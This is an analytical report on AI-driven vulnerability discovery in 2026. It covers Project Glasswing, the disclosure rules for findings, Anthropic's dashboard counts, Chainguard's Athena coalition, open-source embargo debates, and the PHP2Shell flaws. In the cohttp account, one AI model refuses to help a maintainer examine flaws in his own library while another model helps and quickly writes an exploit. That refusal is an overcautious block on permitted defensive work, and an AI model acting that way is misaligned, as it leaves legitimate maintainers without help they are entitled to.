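The launch partners in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received the model to scan their own and open-source code. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone's on notice* also names the Pentagon as a participant.

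Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output. It also donated $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, two open-source security efforts, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The credits are worth up to 25 times as much as the donations. That looks lopsided if fixing flaws is harder than finding them, although partners can also use the model to write patches.

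Estimates of Mythos Preview's lead over other models vary by test. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* cites a US government evaluation in which Mythos Preview achieved 57.2% of the attack goals on a test called ExploitBench, compared with 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 21.4% for GLM-5.2, one of the strongest Chinese models. On an academic benchmark of 898 real flaws, Mythos Preview exploited 157 and GPT-5.5 exploited 120, a narrower gap than on ExploitBench.

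IBM joined in May. On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. The new organisations included companies in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors the first group had barely covered. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

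Anthropic has not had full control over access. A US export control directive forced it to suspend the successor model, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company restored access for a set of US organisations once the government approved. Infrastructure companies that build their security work around such a model could lose access at short notice, particularly if they are outside the US. In October Anthropic began moving Glasswing members into a broader scheme for vetted security professionals.

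### Who controlled a finding

The partner agreements do not appear to be public, so outsiders have to infer who owned a finding. The best evidence is a Reuters report of 18 May, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026), which describes partners as able to share their findings at their own discretion. This suggests that, in practice, a finding belongs to the partner. Anthropic's published disclosure policy covers flaws that Anthropic itself discovers, so its deadlines do not seem to bind partners.

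If Cisco finds a flaw in a Cisco product, the public probably learns of it when Cisco decides to publish. Vendors have always handled their own staff's discoveries this way. With Mythos Preview, they make many more such discoveries, and no outside finder holds them to a disclosure deadline.

Under the original, stricter terms, partners had to keep findings inside the programme (Quartz, 2026). An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters there had never been a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement, but that partners had asked for confidentiality and Anthropic had written it into their contracts. The partners wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings, and they worried that attackers would single them out. The second concern was reasonable, because a company known to have found hundreds of serious flaws in its own products probably hasn't fixed them all yet.

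These terms were a poor fit for shared software. Suppose a partner bank found the Quillzip flaw while searching its own backup system. The bank could protect itself by removing the library, but Quillzip's maintainers and nearly all its other users would be outside the programme. Anthropic had invited partners to scan open-source code, so it is unclear whether the terms stopped them from telling maintainers. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* notes that Anthropic could also have become a bottleneck as findings piled up if it had remained at the centre of all disclosure.

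In the week before the Reuters report, Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally disclose their participation and share findings, tools and code with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the press or the public, provided they followed responsible-disclosure norms. Anthropic said it had adapted the terms as the programme matured so that important information could spread more widely. The bank may now tell Quillzip's maintainers and a content-delivery company that could filter the attack, but the published terms don't require it to tell either.

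### What the partners and Mozilla found

Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days and published its first update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), on 22 May. By then the programme had found more than 10,000 flaws that the company described as high- or critical-severity. Most partners had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which carries and filters web traffic for other companies, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Its team thought the false-positive rate was better than that of human testers. The companies involved reported these totals themselves, and outsiders can't check them while most of the flaws remain secret.

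Firefox is a better example of what happens when whoever finds a flaw can also write and ship the fix. Mozilla, which develops the browser, fixed 61 security bugs in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April. According to Anthropic's update, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The monthly totals don't show how many fixes resulted from the new model, but the 271 flaws suggest that it accounted for much of the increase.

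Mozilla has engineers who know the code, and it sends updates directly to its users. Patching was much slower where Anthropic had to rely on outside maintainers. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source projects by the same date, and maintainers had patched 75 of them. Many of the reports were recent, and some patches may have gone uncounted. But Anthropic also acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

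### What Anthropic's dashboard counts

Anthropic's (2026) dashboard covers flaws that its own models found in open-source software. It leaves out flaws that partners found in their own products, so it can't be used to judge the claim of 10,000 flaws. Its latest figures are from 2 November 2026.

| Count | Number | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Distinct crashes or suspected flaws, before any checking |
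| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that outside security firms examined |
| Confirmed valid | 6,009 | Those the firms judged real, including duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | Confirmed flaws sent to maintainers |
| Reported directly | 3,225 | Findings Anthropic sent without the firms' check, which may include false positives |
| Total reported | 5,087 | Both kinds of report, across 680 projects |
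| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports to which a maintainer responded |
| Patched upstream | 629 | Flaws that maintainers fixed after the report, whether or not users have installed the fix |
| Identifiers issued | 733 | 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories, with some flaws having both |

"Flaws found" could mean any of the first three rows, but only the 6,009 have passed an outside check. The firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic prioritises the candidates it thinks most serious, so the confirmation rate may be lower for the rest. The model also tends to overrate severity. Of 1,752 candidates it had rated high or critical by May, reviewers confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094 as high or critical.

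Nearly two-thirds of the reports went to maintainers without a check by the outside firms. Some maintainers ask for unreviewed findings, and Anthropic's staff may have checked others, but the dashboard gives no breakdown. Some reports that look unpatched may therefore describe flaws that don't exist, which would distort the patch rate.

The firms had also confirmed about 4,100 more flaws than Anthropic had reported after their review. Some of these are duplicates, but Anthropic says that it and the firms have confirmed many flaws they lack the capacity to report. Nobody is working on fixes for these unreported flaws, and no disclosure deadline has started. When the dashboard was new, the security firm VulnCheck worried about this backlog and asked how many of the flaws attackers would find and exploit before Anthropic got to them.

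A post on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) records the dashboard's figures for 22 May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches. Over roughly the next five months, the totals grew by about 650 reports and 100 patches a month. At that pace, maintainers would take nearly four years to patch the 4,458 reported flaws that had no known patch in November, even if Anthropic sent no more. The real backlog is probably smaller, because maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it and will decide not to fix others, and because Anthropic was still finding duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company lowered three of its totals in November after discovering that many of its reported findings repeated others of its own.

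The dashboard also has a ledger of 7,349 entries, each a cryptographic hash of one finding. A hash is a short fingerprint that reveals nothing useful about the original text but changes if the text changes. When Anthropic publishes a finding, anyone can confirm that it matches the earlier entry. This could help settle who found a flaw first, but only if someone has kept a dated copy of the ledger, because the dates shown come from Anthropic's own records. A platform provider can't tell from a hash whether it runs the affected software.

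### Did early access make a difference?

The partners might have found more flaws in 2026 anyway, since everyone's tools were improving. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (November 2026), Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London tries to separate the effect of early access from that general improvement. He compares 13 firms (the launch partners plus IBM) with 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic has barred Chinese-controlled companies from using any of its models since September 2025, so none of the comparison firms could join Glasswing, even after it expanded in June.

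The main estimate covers October 2025 to September 2026 and uses public vulnerability records, including CVE records and China's national database. If N is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public in a given month, the model is

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error

The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft having far more products than a router manufacturer. The month effect accounts for changes that affected all firms. Access is 1 for a Glasswing firm once it has the model and 0 otherwise, so β measures how much more the Glasswing firms' disclosures grew than the others'. The estimate is 0.784. Since exp(0.784) is about 2.19, disclosures rose by about 120%, or about 36 extra flaws per firm per month.

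| Comparison | Period | Estimated change in disclosures | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | To September 2026 | +119% | +46% to +228% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms | To May 2026 | +40% | −5% to +107% |
| 267 Chinese firms, with a pretend launch a year earlier | To September 2025 | −3% | −21% to +18% |

The ranges come from the paper's standard errors, which may be too small because only 13 firms had access. Other tests designed for small groups still find a clear increase relative to Chinese firms. The pretend launch, a check on the method, shows no effect, as it should.

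The gap between 119% and 40% matters a lot for judging how much Mythos Preview helped. Part of it may be timing. The comparison with non-Chinese firms stops in May because some of them may have gained access in June, and the monthly estimates against Chinese firms were also lower in the early months of access. But the Chinese firms were also cut off from the publicly available US models, which improved during the same period. Mosk adjusts for the advantage that Glasswing firms already had from February, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and the effect remains, but that adjustment may not remove the effect of public models released after April. The 119% may therefore combine the benefit of Mythos Preview with the benefit of having access to US models at all. For an infrastructure company in Europe or the US deciding whether early access is worth having, the 40% is more relevant, though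 much less certain.

The average Glasswing firm went from publishing about 4 internally found flaws a month to 32, which is good evidence that something changed inside these firms. But internal finds account for only about a third of the total increase, or two-fifths if flaws with no finder credited in the vendor's advisory are counted as internal. Reports credited to outsiders roughly tripled. Most outsiders had no access to Mythos Preview, although partners may have found some flaws in each other's products.

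Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, so the increase was not limited to minor flaws. The new disclosures don't appear to be a released backlog, since the median time between reserving a CVE identifier and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22. The study finds no sign that vendors became slower at fixing flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, but its data include only flaws that vendors eventually fixed and disclosed. The estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, while Anthropic said the wider programme had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. The groups are different sizes, but most of the findings must still have been private.

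The extra disclosures did not clearly help or hurt attackers. The share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by about 0.9 percentage points from 1.4%, but only because the total number of flaws grew. In both periods, attackers exploited about 6.5 flaws a month within three months of publication. The abstract's conclusion that defenders fixed more flaws "before attackers exploited them" is therefore true of the additional flaws, but it doesn't follow that there were fewer attacks. The counts are too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall, and attackers had probably prepared many of the 2026 zero-days before the launch. The study also has no data on when users installed the fixes.

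Outside researchers seem to have shifted away from Glasswing firms' code after the launch. Those who had previously worked only on that code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese vendors' code. Some of the decline may continue an earlier trend. If the shift is real, companies without early access got some extra help from researchers who found the large firms' code less rewarding than before.

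### The case for a head start, and the complaint about who gets it

In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and feared that some would release them without safeguards. It argued that a head start would let vendors of the most widely used software fix flaws before attackers could find them cheaply. The Firefox attacks developed by the freely downloadable GLM 5.3 suggest that Anthropic's forecast was reasonable.

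The value of a head start depends on how many fixes vendors finish before it ends. Mozilla made good use of the time. Results in open-source software were much weaker, with 629 patches in November out of 5,087 reports, and a lack of findings was not the reason.

Choosing large firms first is also defensible if the aim is to protect as many people as possible with a limited number of participants. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, hospitals outside the programme are protected from that flaw once they install the update. But the programme had about 200 organisations after June, while Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools. A smaller hosting company that wasn't included still had to use weaker models to defend its systems against the same attackers.

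In *Security and Vendor response*, Karan Saini of OpenUK, an organisation that promotes open technology, accepts that publishing a patch can help attackers before most users install it. But Saini worries that companies are now restricting both the models that find flaws and the fixes that remove them, so those who can pay get protection first for software everyone relies on. This concern also applies to Lightwell, a service from IBM and Red Hat whose premium tier began with financial companies.

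The complaint is much stronger for a shared library than for a partner's own products, which other people usually can't fix anyway and whose customers benefit from the partner's early start. If the bank installs a private fix for Quillzip, everyone else remains exposed until the public version arrives, and the bank has less reason to speed up its release. The fairness of early access then depends on how long everyone else has to wait.

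### Athena pools findings before publication

Chainguard, a company that sells maintained versions of open-source software, has built a business around that gap. On 15 June it launched Athena, a coalition for sharing unpublished flaws (Chainguard, 2026). Founding members included BNY, Cisco, Cloudflare, Docker, JPMorganChase and PwC. Help Net Security's *The Chainguard Athena coalition already shipped 2,000 patches* (2026) reports that many submissions come from Glasswing and from Daybreak, OpenAI's comparable programme. Athena therefore gives Glasswing partners somewhere to send flaws they find in other people's code.

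A member submits a finding through an encrypted portal and decides what to share, with whom, and how long the embargo lasts. SecurityWeek reports that the member can share it with the whole coalition or a trusted subset. Chainguard checks for duplicates, traces when the flaw entered the code, and builds a fix. According to Chainguard's *Athena*, members can install private fixed versions for 30 days before disclosure. Chainguard then passes the fix to Akrites, a Linux Foundation effort that works with maintainers to get it into the public project. If only old versions are vulnerable, Chainguard discloses the flaw itself and releases the patch to everyone the same day.

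Athena also gives platform providers a defined way to receive early warning, which the AI developers' disclosure policies do not. According to Chainguard's *Expanding Athena*, a security or network company submits a description of the software it cares about, the kinds of flaw it can block and the notice it needs. A person at Chainguard checks this description, and software then matches each new flaw to the companies that could act on it. For example, a company that filters web traffic doesn't need to hear about a flaw that only someone sitting at the machine can exploit. This matching could reduce the trade-off between warning enough companies and risking a leak, though it still relies on Chainguard choosing recipients well.

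In *Follow the money*, Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, answered the complaint about payment. Members who set no conditions on their findings can submit them for free, and network companies that can block attacks get advance notice for free. Chainguard charges members who want an embargo or control over who learns of the flaw. Lorenc argues that such conditions cost money and that charging for them encourages shorter embargoes. He also argues that refusing an embargo would not make the fix public, because the submitter could take the finding elsewhere or keep it.

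Lorenc's claim that "nobody is ever less protected because someone else paid" is harder to accept, because he says in the same article that Chainguard holds back a finished fix from its own customers during a paid embargo. Those customers are less protected than they would be if Chainguard shipped the fix immediately. The claim holds only if Chainguard would otherwise never have received the finding, which may be true only in some cases. Chainguard's accounts also differ on who gets the early fixes. On its Athena page, Chainguard offers them to members, while Lorenc says a paying submitter gets early protection for its own findings.

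Pooling so many unpublished flaws creates an obvious target for attackers. In Chainguard's *Summer of Clearinghouses*, Lorenc argues that the danger depends on how many flaws are waiting at one time, not on how many have passed through. He expects several large pools, since a single one would worry regulators and competitors, and says that if Athena's pool is growing, "we're failing". Shorter waits do keep the pool smaller. In a steady system, the number of flaws waiting equals the number arriving per day multiplied by the days each one waits, so 100 new flaws a day means 3,000 in the pool with a 30-day wait and 9,000 with a 90-day wait. But sending fixes to members faster doesn't shorten the wait, because a flaw leaves the pool only when it becomes public, which depends on the submitter's embargo and on the maintainers.

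Disclosure started later than Chainguard expected. At launch, Chainguard had processed more than 20,000 findings and predicted the first coordinated disclosures in about a month. Three weeks later, it had processed more than 40,000. It announced the start of disclosures on 28 September, 105 days after launch. Any flaw that was in the pool at launch and disclosed only then had stayed secret for longer than Google's or Anthropic's 90-day deadline would normally allow. The number of such flaws could be much smaller than these totals suggest, because many of the 40,000 findings were already fixed in the latest version of the software or may not have been valid.

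Saini proposes two measures of whether outsiders are losing out: how long members have a fix before it reaches the public project, and what share of findings lead to a public fix. No vendor had published either when Saini wrote. Lorenc promised to publish the share of fixes that reach the public project and the median time from finding to shipped fix. That median would measure how quickly Chainguard works rather than how long everyone else waits. In July Chainguard said only about 6% of one major programme's findings had led to upstream fixes. It did not name the programme, but 6% matches the first count on Anthropic's dashboard. Chainguard thought even well-run disclosure might reach only half of projects.

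By November, the Athena page listed 21,175 validated zero-days but none of the promised measures. Chainguard's reliability in keeping embargoes had also come into question. *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* (Gooding, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation accused Chainguard in October of breaking an embargo by releasing PHP fixes early. Lorenc cited reports of exploitation in Chainguard's defence, but *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) rejects that defence.

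## Open-source maintainers and the value of embargoes

Many open-source maintainers have begun to doubt that secrecy is worth the work, although some Athena members pay Chainguard to keep a finding secret longer. An embargo limits who can help with a fix, and it protects users only as long as outsiders don't find the flaw themselves. In 2026 small teams received more reports than they could handle privately, and outsiders needed less information to find the same flaws.

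### The oss-security debate

On 28 April, Stanley (2026) asked in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* whether commercial AI services were undermining embargoes. Jeremy Stanley coordinates vulnerability reports for OpenStack, a widely used set of cloud software, and his message opened a long thread on oss-security, a public mailing list. He had seen maintainers use these services to write fixes and advisories for flaws still under embargo. If the operators train new models on what users type, later users might find the same flaw more easily or even receive its details. Stanley was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could trivially find any flaw discovered with a language model, and to stop using embargoes for those flaws.

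Greg Dahlman replied the same day that training is too slow for this to be the main concern. Colleagues who wrote to Stanley similarly estimated that new data takes about six months to reach a public model, twice OpenStack's 90-day limit on embargoes. They added that some business contracts require one customer's text to be kept from other customers. Stanley did not entirely trust the contracts, and he did not expect the delay to stay that long. Dahlman worried more about AI coding tools, some of which can read a developer's files without prompting for permission. That seems the more urgent risk, since such a tool could send an embargoed patch to an outside service the same day.

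But attackers can rediscover a flaw without a leak. Jacob Bachmeyer argued that anyone who asks a model a similar question will get a similar answer, so maintainers should treat flaws found this way as already public. Willy Tarreau, who leads development of the traffic-management program HAProxy, agreed. He thinks embargoes now work against security because, while maintainers wait, users stay exposed to anyone lucky enough to find the same problem. He also thinks an attacker doesn't need the strongest model, only the determination to run a small one several times. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle listed other maintainers who seemed to agree, including those of the Linux kernel and of three programs that run the internet's naming system (BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS).

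Dahlman objected that it matters whether a small model on a Mac Mini found the flaw or Anthropic spent tens of thousands of dollars searching for it. This seems to be the most useful distinction in the thread, because an embargo mainly helps when a flaw is expensive to find. Finders could help by stating in each report which model they used and roughly what the search cost.

There was little data on how often flaws are rediscovered. ROI AI, which had reported a dozen flaws to OpenStack, wrote that Stanley had not called any of them invalid or a duplicate. That is weak evidence against frequent rediscovery, because the sample is small and attackers who find the same flaws don't report them. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, by Jeff Kaufman, describes a case of rediscovery in which two researchers reported the same flaw in ESP, a network encryption protocol, nine hours apart.

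Stanley also had practical reasons for considering handling reports in public. The flood of reports was causing accidents that broke embargoes before fixes were ready or distributors had enough warning. Many developers relied so heavily on AI assistance that they resisted working without it on embargoed flaws. Public reports would also let more of the community help. For the time being, he decided to keep reminding colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes and to be careful with shared AI services.

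### The cohttp flaw

Four months later, a path-traversal flaw in cohttp, a web library for the programming language OCaml, seemed to confirm Tarreau's view. Such a flaw lets a web request reach files outside the folder that the server should share. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) is the maintainer's account. Most of the dates come from the release announcement, *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)*, and public vulnerability records.

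| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| The week before the release | Anil Madhavapeddy privately receives Sapphire Livingstone's report through the trading firm Jane Street. The finder used Claude Fable. |
| Before he examines the patch in detail | Fable refuses to help him look for related flaws. DeepSeek V4 Pro finds several, and his agent writes an exploit for a local server in under a minute. |
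| Date not given | He opens a public pull request, a proposed code change that anyone can read, containing the fix. |
| About ten minutes later | His website receives requests that match the flaw's pattern. |
| 20 August | Publication date on the advisory |
| 22 August | Madhavapeddy releases cohttp 6.3.0. |
| 29 August | The CVE record appears. |
| End of August | Debian lists all its cohttp packages as vulnerable. |

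The ten-minute figure needs some care because Madhavapeddy reports probes, not a break-in, and automated scanners have sent similar requests to web servers for decades. The server's logs from earlier weeks would show how unusual these probes were. His inference that automated systems were monitoring public code repositories is plausible, and his own agent's speed suggests that an attacker could have acted within ten minutes.

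The case is a good argument against reviewing a serious security fix in public before release, but a much weaker one against keeping the flaw secret until then. Madhavapeddy ended the secrecy himself when he opened the pull request, because he wanted more people to check the fix. He says such review normally takes a few days, with a release within a week or two. The announcement credits three reviewers besides him. If nobody else contributed, a private branch would have given him the same review without showing attackers the fix.

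Madhavapeddy's experiment with his own agents bears more directly on embargoes. He told DeepSeek roughly what kind of problem to look for and where, and concluded that a rumour would have been enough for an attacker. He also cites a test by Fang and colleagues in which a GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when given their public descriptions but only 7% without them. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4 and may need much smaller hints, but attackers still need some hint, such as a mailing-list question or an odd code change, and an embargo can keep it from them.

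Downstream users learned of the fix slowly. CIRCL's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026), a copy of the advisory, gives a publication time two days before the release. That may only be when someone drafted the advisory, but if it was public by then, users had a description of the flaw and no fixed version to install. OSV's *CVE-2026-82481* (2026) rates the flaw 8.7 out of 10 and contains the CVE record, which came a week after the release. Debian's *CVE-2026-82481* showed no fixed package in any listed release, including the development version, so anyone who relied on Debian's packages remained exposed for at least a week after the fix was public.

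### How many reports maintainers can handle

The curl project maintains a data-transfer program and library that much internet infrastructure uses. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that the project's seven-person security team received three or four reports a week. In his weekly letter of 24 October 2026, during a wave of reports, he put the rate at about ten a day, some twenty times higher. Two weeks earlier, the team already had 24 vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, a record for the project, in a release cycle two weeks shorter than usual.

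The increase was even larger at rclone, a program for copying files to cloud storage. Willison (2026) quotes its maintainer, Nick Craig-Wood, as saying that the project received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and then more than 40 in a single month. Craig-Wood thought that about 75% of them contained something that needed attention, so he couldn't ignore them. Both projects' figures come from unusually busy periods and are not long-run averages.

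The public catalogues have fallen behind as well. Craig-Wood said GitHub used to assign a CVE identifier in two or three days but now took three or four weeks, so he released fixes with a placeholder instead of the number. In April 2026 the US National Vulnerability Database decided to enrich only priority entries with information such as severity scores and lists of affected products, which companies use to work out which systems need an update.

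For other entries, companies need another source. The CVE record for cohttp describes the flaw in one sentence, while the OCaml community's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *OSEC-2026-16*, names the affected functions. Platform providers can get what they need from such advisories, but overworked volunteers have to write them, and providers have to follow the records of many small communities. Some projects also leave out scores on principle, such as curl, whose disclosure policy rejects the CVSS scale and leaves scoring to other organisations.

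### Private coordination with advance notice

The curl project still uses an embargo for its most serious flaws. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced on 7 October that the team had brought the next release forward by a few weeks to fix a high-severity flaw, CVE-2026-92392. He withheld all details until the release on 14 October. Before then, the project planned to share the flaw and its fix with a private list of operating-system distributors and with customers who pay for curl support.

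This approach is a lot of work for a small project. Only the person who reported the flaw and the security team can work on the fix, and someone has to prepare the advisory, notify the distributors and coordinate the disclosure date. Stenberg also prepared fixes for three older versions of curl so that they could come out the same day.

Platform providers on the list can test and schedule the update before attackers see it. Providers outside it get only the public date. A content-delivery company without its own operating system would probably have to buy support or hope that someone else passes on the warning. Even companies on the list get little time, because curl notifies them no more than seven days before a release, and the list does not accept longer embargoes.

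The final step in curl's policy looks risky after the cohttp case. The team may move a private fix into the public repository up to 48 hours before the release, for final tests and reviews. If automated tools can recognise a fix within ten minutes, two days is a long time to leave it visible before users can install a release. The team could reduce this risk by completing as many tests as possible in private and publishing the code and the release together.

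### Public fixing without an embargo

Some maintainers objected to embargoes before the current flood of reports. LWN, a Linux news site, reported in 2025 that Nick Wellnhofer, who maintained the widely used library libxml2, would treat security flaws like any other bug, making reports public immediately and fixing the flaws when maintainers had time.

curl adopted a limited version of this on 26 October 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explains that flaws rated low or medium now go straight to the public issue tracker, while high and critical ones stay private. More than 90% of submissions in recent years were below high, so the team can reserve secrecy for a small minority. Anyone can help assess the others, write fixes or look for similar mistakes nearby. Stenberg had noticed that AI-using researchers searched each new set of curl fixes for omissions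 as soon as they appeared, and he hoped that public work would bring some of that scrutiny before the release.

Stenberg doesn't expect this to reduce the work needed for each report, only to share it among more people, but Dahlman argued that dropping embargoes would interrupt developers more and slow them down. Public handling may also discourage some finders. ROI AI argued that it puts maintainers under more time pressure and helps attackers. When OpenStack made one of ROI AI's serious reports public, the company said it would not have submitted the report had it known that would happen.

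When maintainers make a flaw report public before releasing a fix, platform providers see it early, but so does everyone else, including attackers. A company with enough staff can write a filter or test a proposed fix immediately, but one that waits for packaged releases is exposed for longer. If the maintainers of Quillzip, the invented compression library, had made the report of their high-severity flaw public in this way, attackers would have had 57 days to use it before the fixed version appeared.

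curl's threshold avoids the worst of this as long as the ratings are right. Stenberg considers it a small risk that researchers will post a serious flaw publicly by mistake, because they almost never understate a problem. That may be true of curl, where AI-assisted reporters tend to exaggerate, but a flaw's importance can also become clear only later. Brotli, a compression library, seems to be an example. According to BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Brotli’s “harmless” bug just became an RCE affecting half the internet*, a security newsletter, OpenAI found and fixed a bug there in February without anyone flagging it as a security issue. In October it turned out to be a critical flaw that also affected Node.js, Python, curl and the network software Envoy and Istio. Even so, curl's split makes sense for a small team, because it spends the limited time available for private work on the flaws that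 could do the most harm.

### Routine releases with unmarked fixes

Tarreau instead removes unneeded details from the notes that accompany each code change, merges the fix and issues a release. Users can get protection without waiting for an embargo to end, and the project doesn't have to manage a separate secret process. But its maintainers have to release often and make each release safe to install. When another participant wondered whether projects might abandon releases and tell everyone to use the latest development code, Tarreau thought that would cause more problems than it solved. Stable versions give users something dependable while developers take risks elsewhere.

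The missing labels cause problems for downstream companies. Yves-Alexis Perez, writing from a Debian address, replied that Tarreau's practice also hides security changes from the people who integrate the software. He said they don't have time to study every change in every project and definitely miss things. Distributors that maintain older versions are particularly affected, because they need to know which fixes to copy into them. In the case of the Brotli fix, by the newsletter's account, no patch shipped for eight months because nobody had marked the change as a security fix, although the omission appears to have been a mistake rather than a policy.

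Leaving out the security label doesn't hide a fix from attackers, who routinely search patches for silent fixes, as jericho.blog's *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (2026) points out. Kaufman argues that AI makes this search easier, since a model can evaluate every code change as it appears, and that the search is more likely to pay off because so many changes now fix security flaws.

Suppose a hosting company installs marked security releases within two days and all other updates once a month. An unmarked fix then waits about 15 days on average, or 13 days longer than a marked one. Omitting the label helps this company only if it delays attackers by more than 13 days, which seems unlikely if the attackers use a model to read every change. Leaving it out makes more sense for companies that install every release automatically, since they don't need the label to act quickly.

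A commenter on Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) lists Madhavapeddy's proposals as private development, continuous shipping and "virtual patching", the filtering that commercial content-delivery companies offer. These would work well together. Private development avoids the mistake in the cohttp case, and continuous shipping shortens the wait for a release. Filtering protects systems still waiting for the update, but the project has to tell at least some providers about the flaw to get it.

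### What maintainers make of the AI developers' help

Anthropic offers maintainers candidate patches, an agreed reporting pace and free scanning through its OSS Scanner. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the scanner in unusual detail. A curl maintainer applied in late October, and on 5 November the project received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single automated email, along with 23 ordinary bugs. The scanner had rated one of the 45 medium and the rest low.

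The curl team confirmed five of the reports as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. It classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have introduced the vulnerability it described. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but classified far too many issues as vulnerabilities. He also noted that curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

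Outside firms confirmed as valid 94% of the candidates they had reviewed for Anthropic's dashboard. Of the 45 curl reports, 41 (91%) described a real problem, but only 11% described what the maintainers considered a vulnerability. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the dashboard covers different findings and the firms may use a stricter test than "a real problem". Still, a high confirmation rate from outside reviewers doesn't guarantee that maintainers will think the findings deserve security treatment.

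Curl's maintainers still had to pace the scanner's reports themselves, and Stenberg posted them over several days to soften the effect on his team. Under curl's new rules, the reports became public as soon as he posted them, so for this project it hardly matters which of Anthropic's disclosure deadlines applies to the scanner. By 18 November, eleven of the reported bugs remained unaddressed, so the team had dealt with about 30 in under two weeks. That is impressive, but the work took maintainers away from other tasks to fix problems that, by Stenberg's account, users had never run into.

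Maintainers have mixed views of candidate patches. In the oss-security thread, Lucas Holt asked anyone who publishes a flaw to at least include a possible patch. Brian May warned that a simple patch can look right and still hide a serious security problem, citing a 2006 change to Debian's version of OpenSSL. Stenberg found that some of the scanner's patches were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix.

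Anthropic also suggests using models to sort reports, remove duplicates and draft fixes. Jeffrey Walton thought these were good ideas, but only for projects with thorough tests, since people may not check everything the model does. Small projects may have neither the tests nor the time to write them. Maintainers may also lack access to a model that will help. Madhavapeddy could not use Fable to investigate a flaw in his own library because he was not part of Glasswing, but DeepSeek did not refuse to help him. In this case, the safeguard slowed down the maintainer and would not have stopped an attacker who used DeepSeek.

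Stenberg said curl might reconsider taking part if the scanner's findings stayed this trivial. A minimum severity for reports would reduce maintainers' workload, but it would also exclude some useful ones. If Anthropic had sent only the findings it rated medium or higher, curl would have received one report instead of 45, and its maintainers would have missed four minor vulnerabilities and 36 ordinary bugs.

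## The PHP flaws of 2026: discovery and advance warning to hosting companies

curl can discuss minor flaws in public because attackers gain little from reading about them early. PHP's maintainers could not do that with two flaws that became their top priority in August 2026. PHP is a programming language that runs on web servers and builds pages when visitors ask for them. Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, put its share at 70% of all websites. They work for Wiz, a cloud-security firm owned by Google. WordPress, Drupal and Joomla, three popular systems for building websites, all run on PHP, and so does the software behind Wikipedia.

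### What the flaws allowed

*Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), published by the PHP Foundation, a non-profit that pays some of the language's developers, describes the two flaws. PHP limits how much memory each request may use. In the first flaw, a request that reached this limit at the wrong moment could leave behind half-finished internal data that PHP might later treat as valid. In the second, a fatal error could leave PHP pointing at memory that had belonged to an earlier request. Under the right conditions, either flaw let an attacker run code on the server without logging in.

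Wiz's researchers also showed that an attacker could read the memory of a running PHP process, which may contain passwords and keys from other people's requests. They found that nearly every version of PHP back to 5.4 had at least one of the two flaws. The PHP team rated both 9.2 out of 10, and the pair became known as PHP2Shell.

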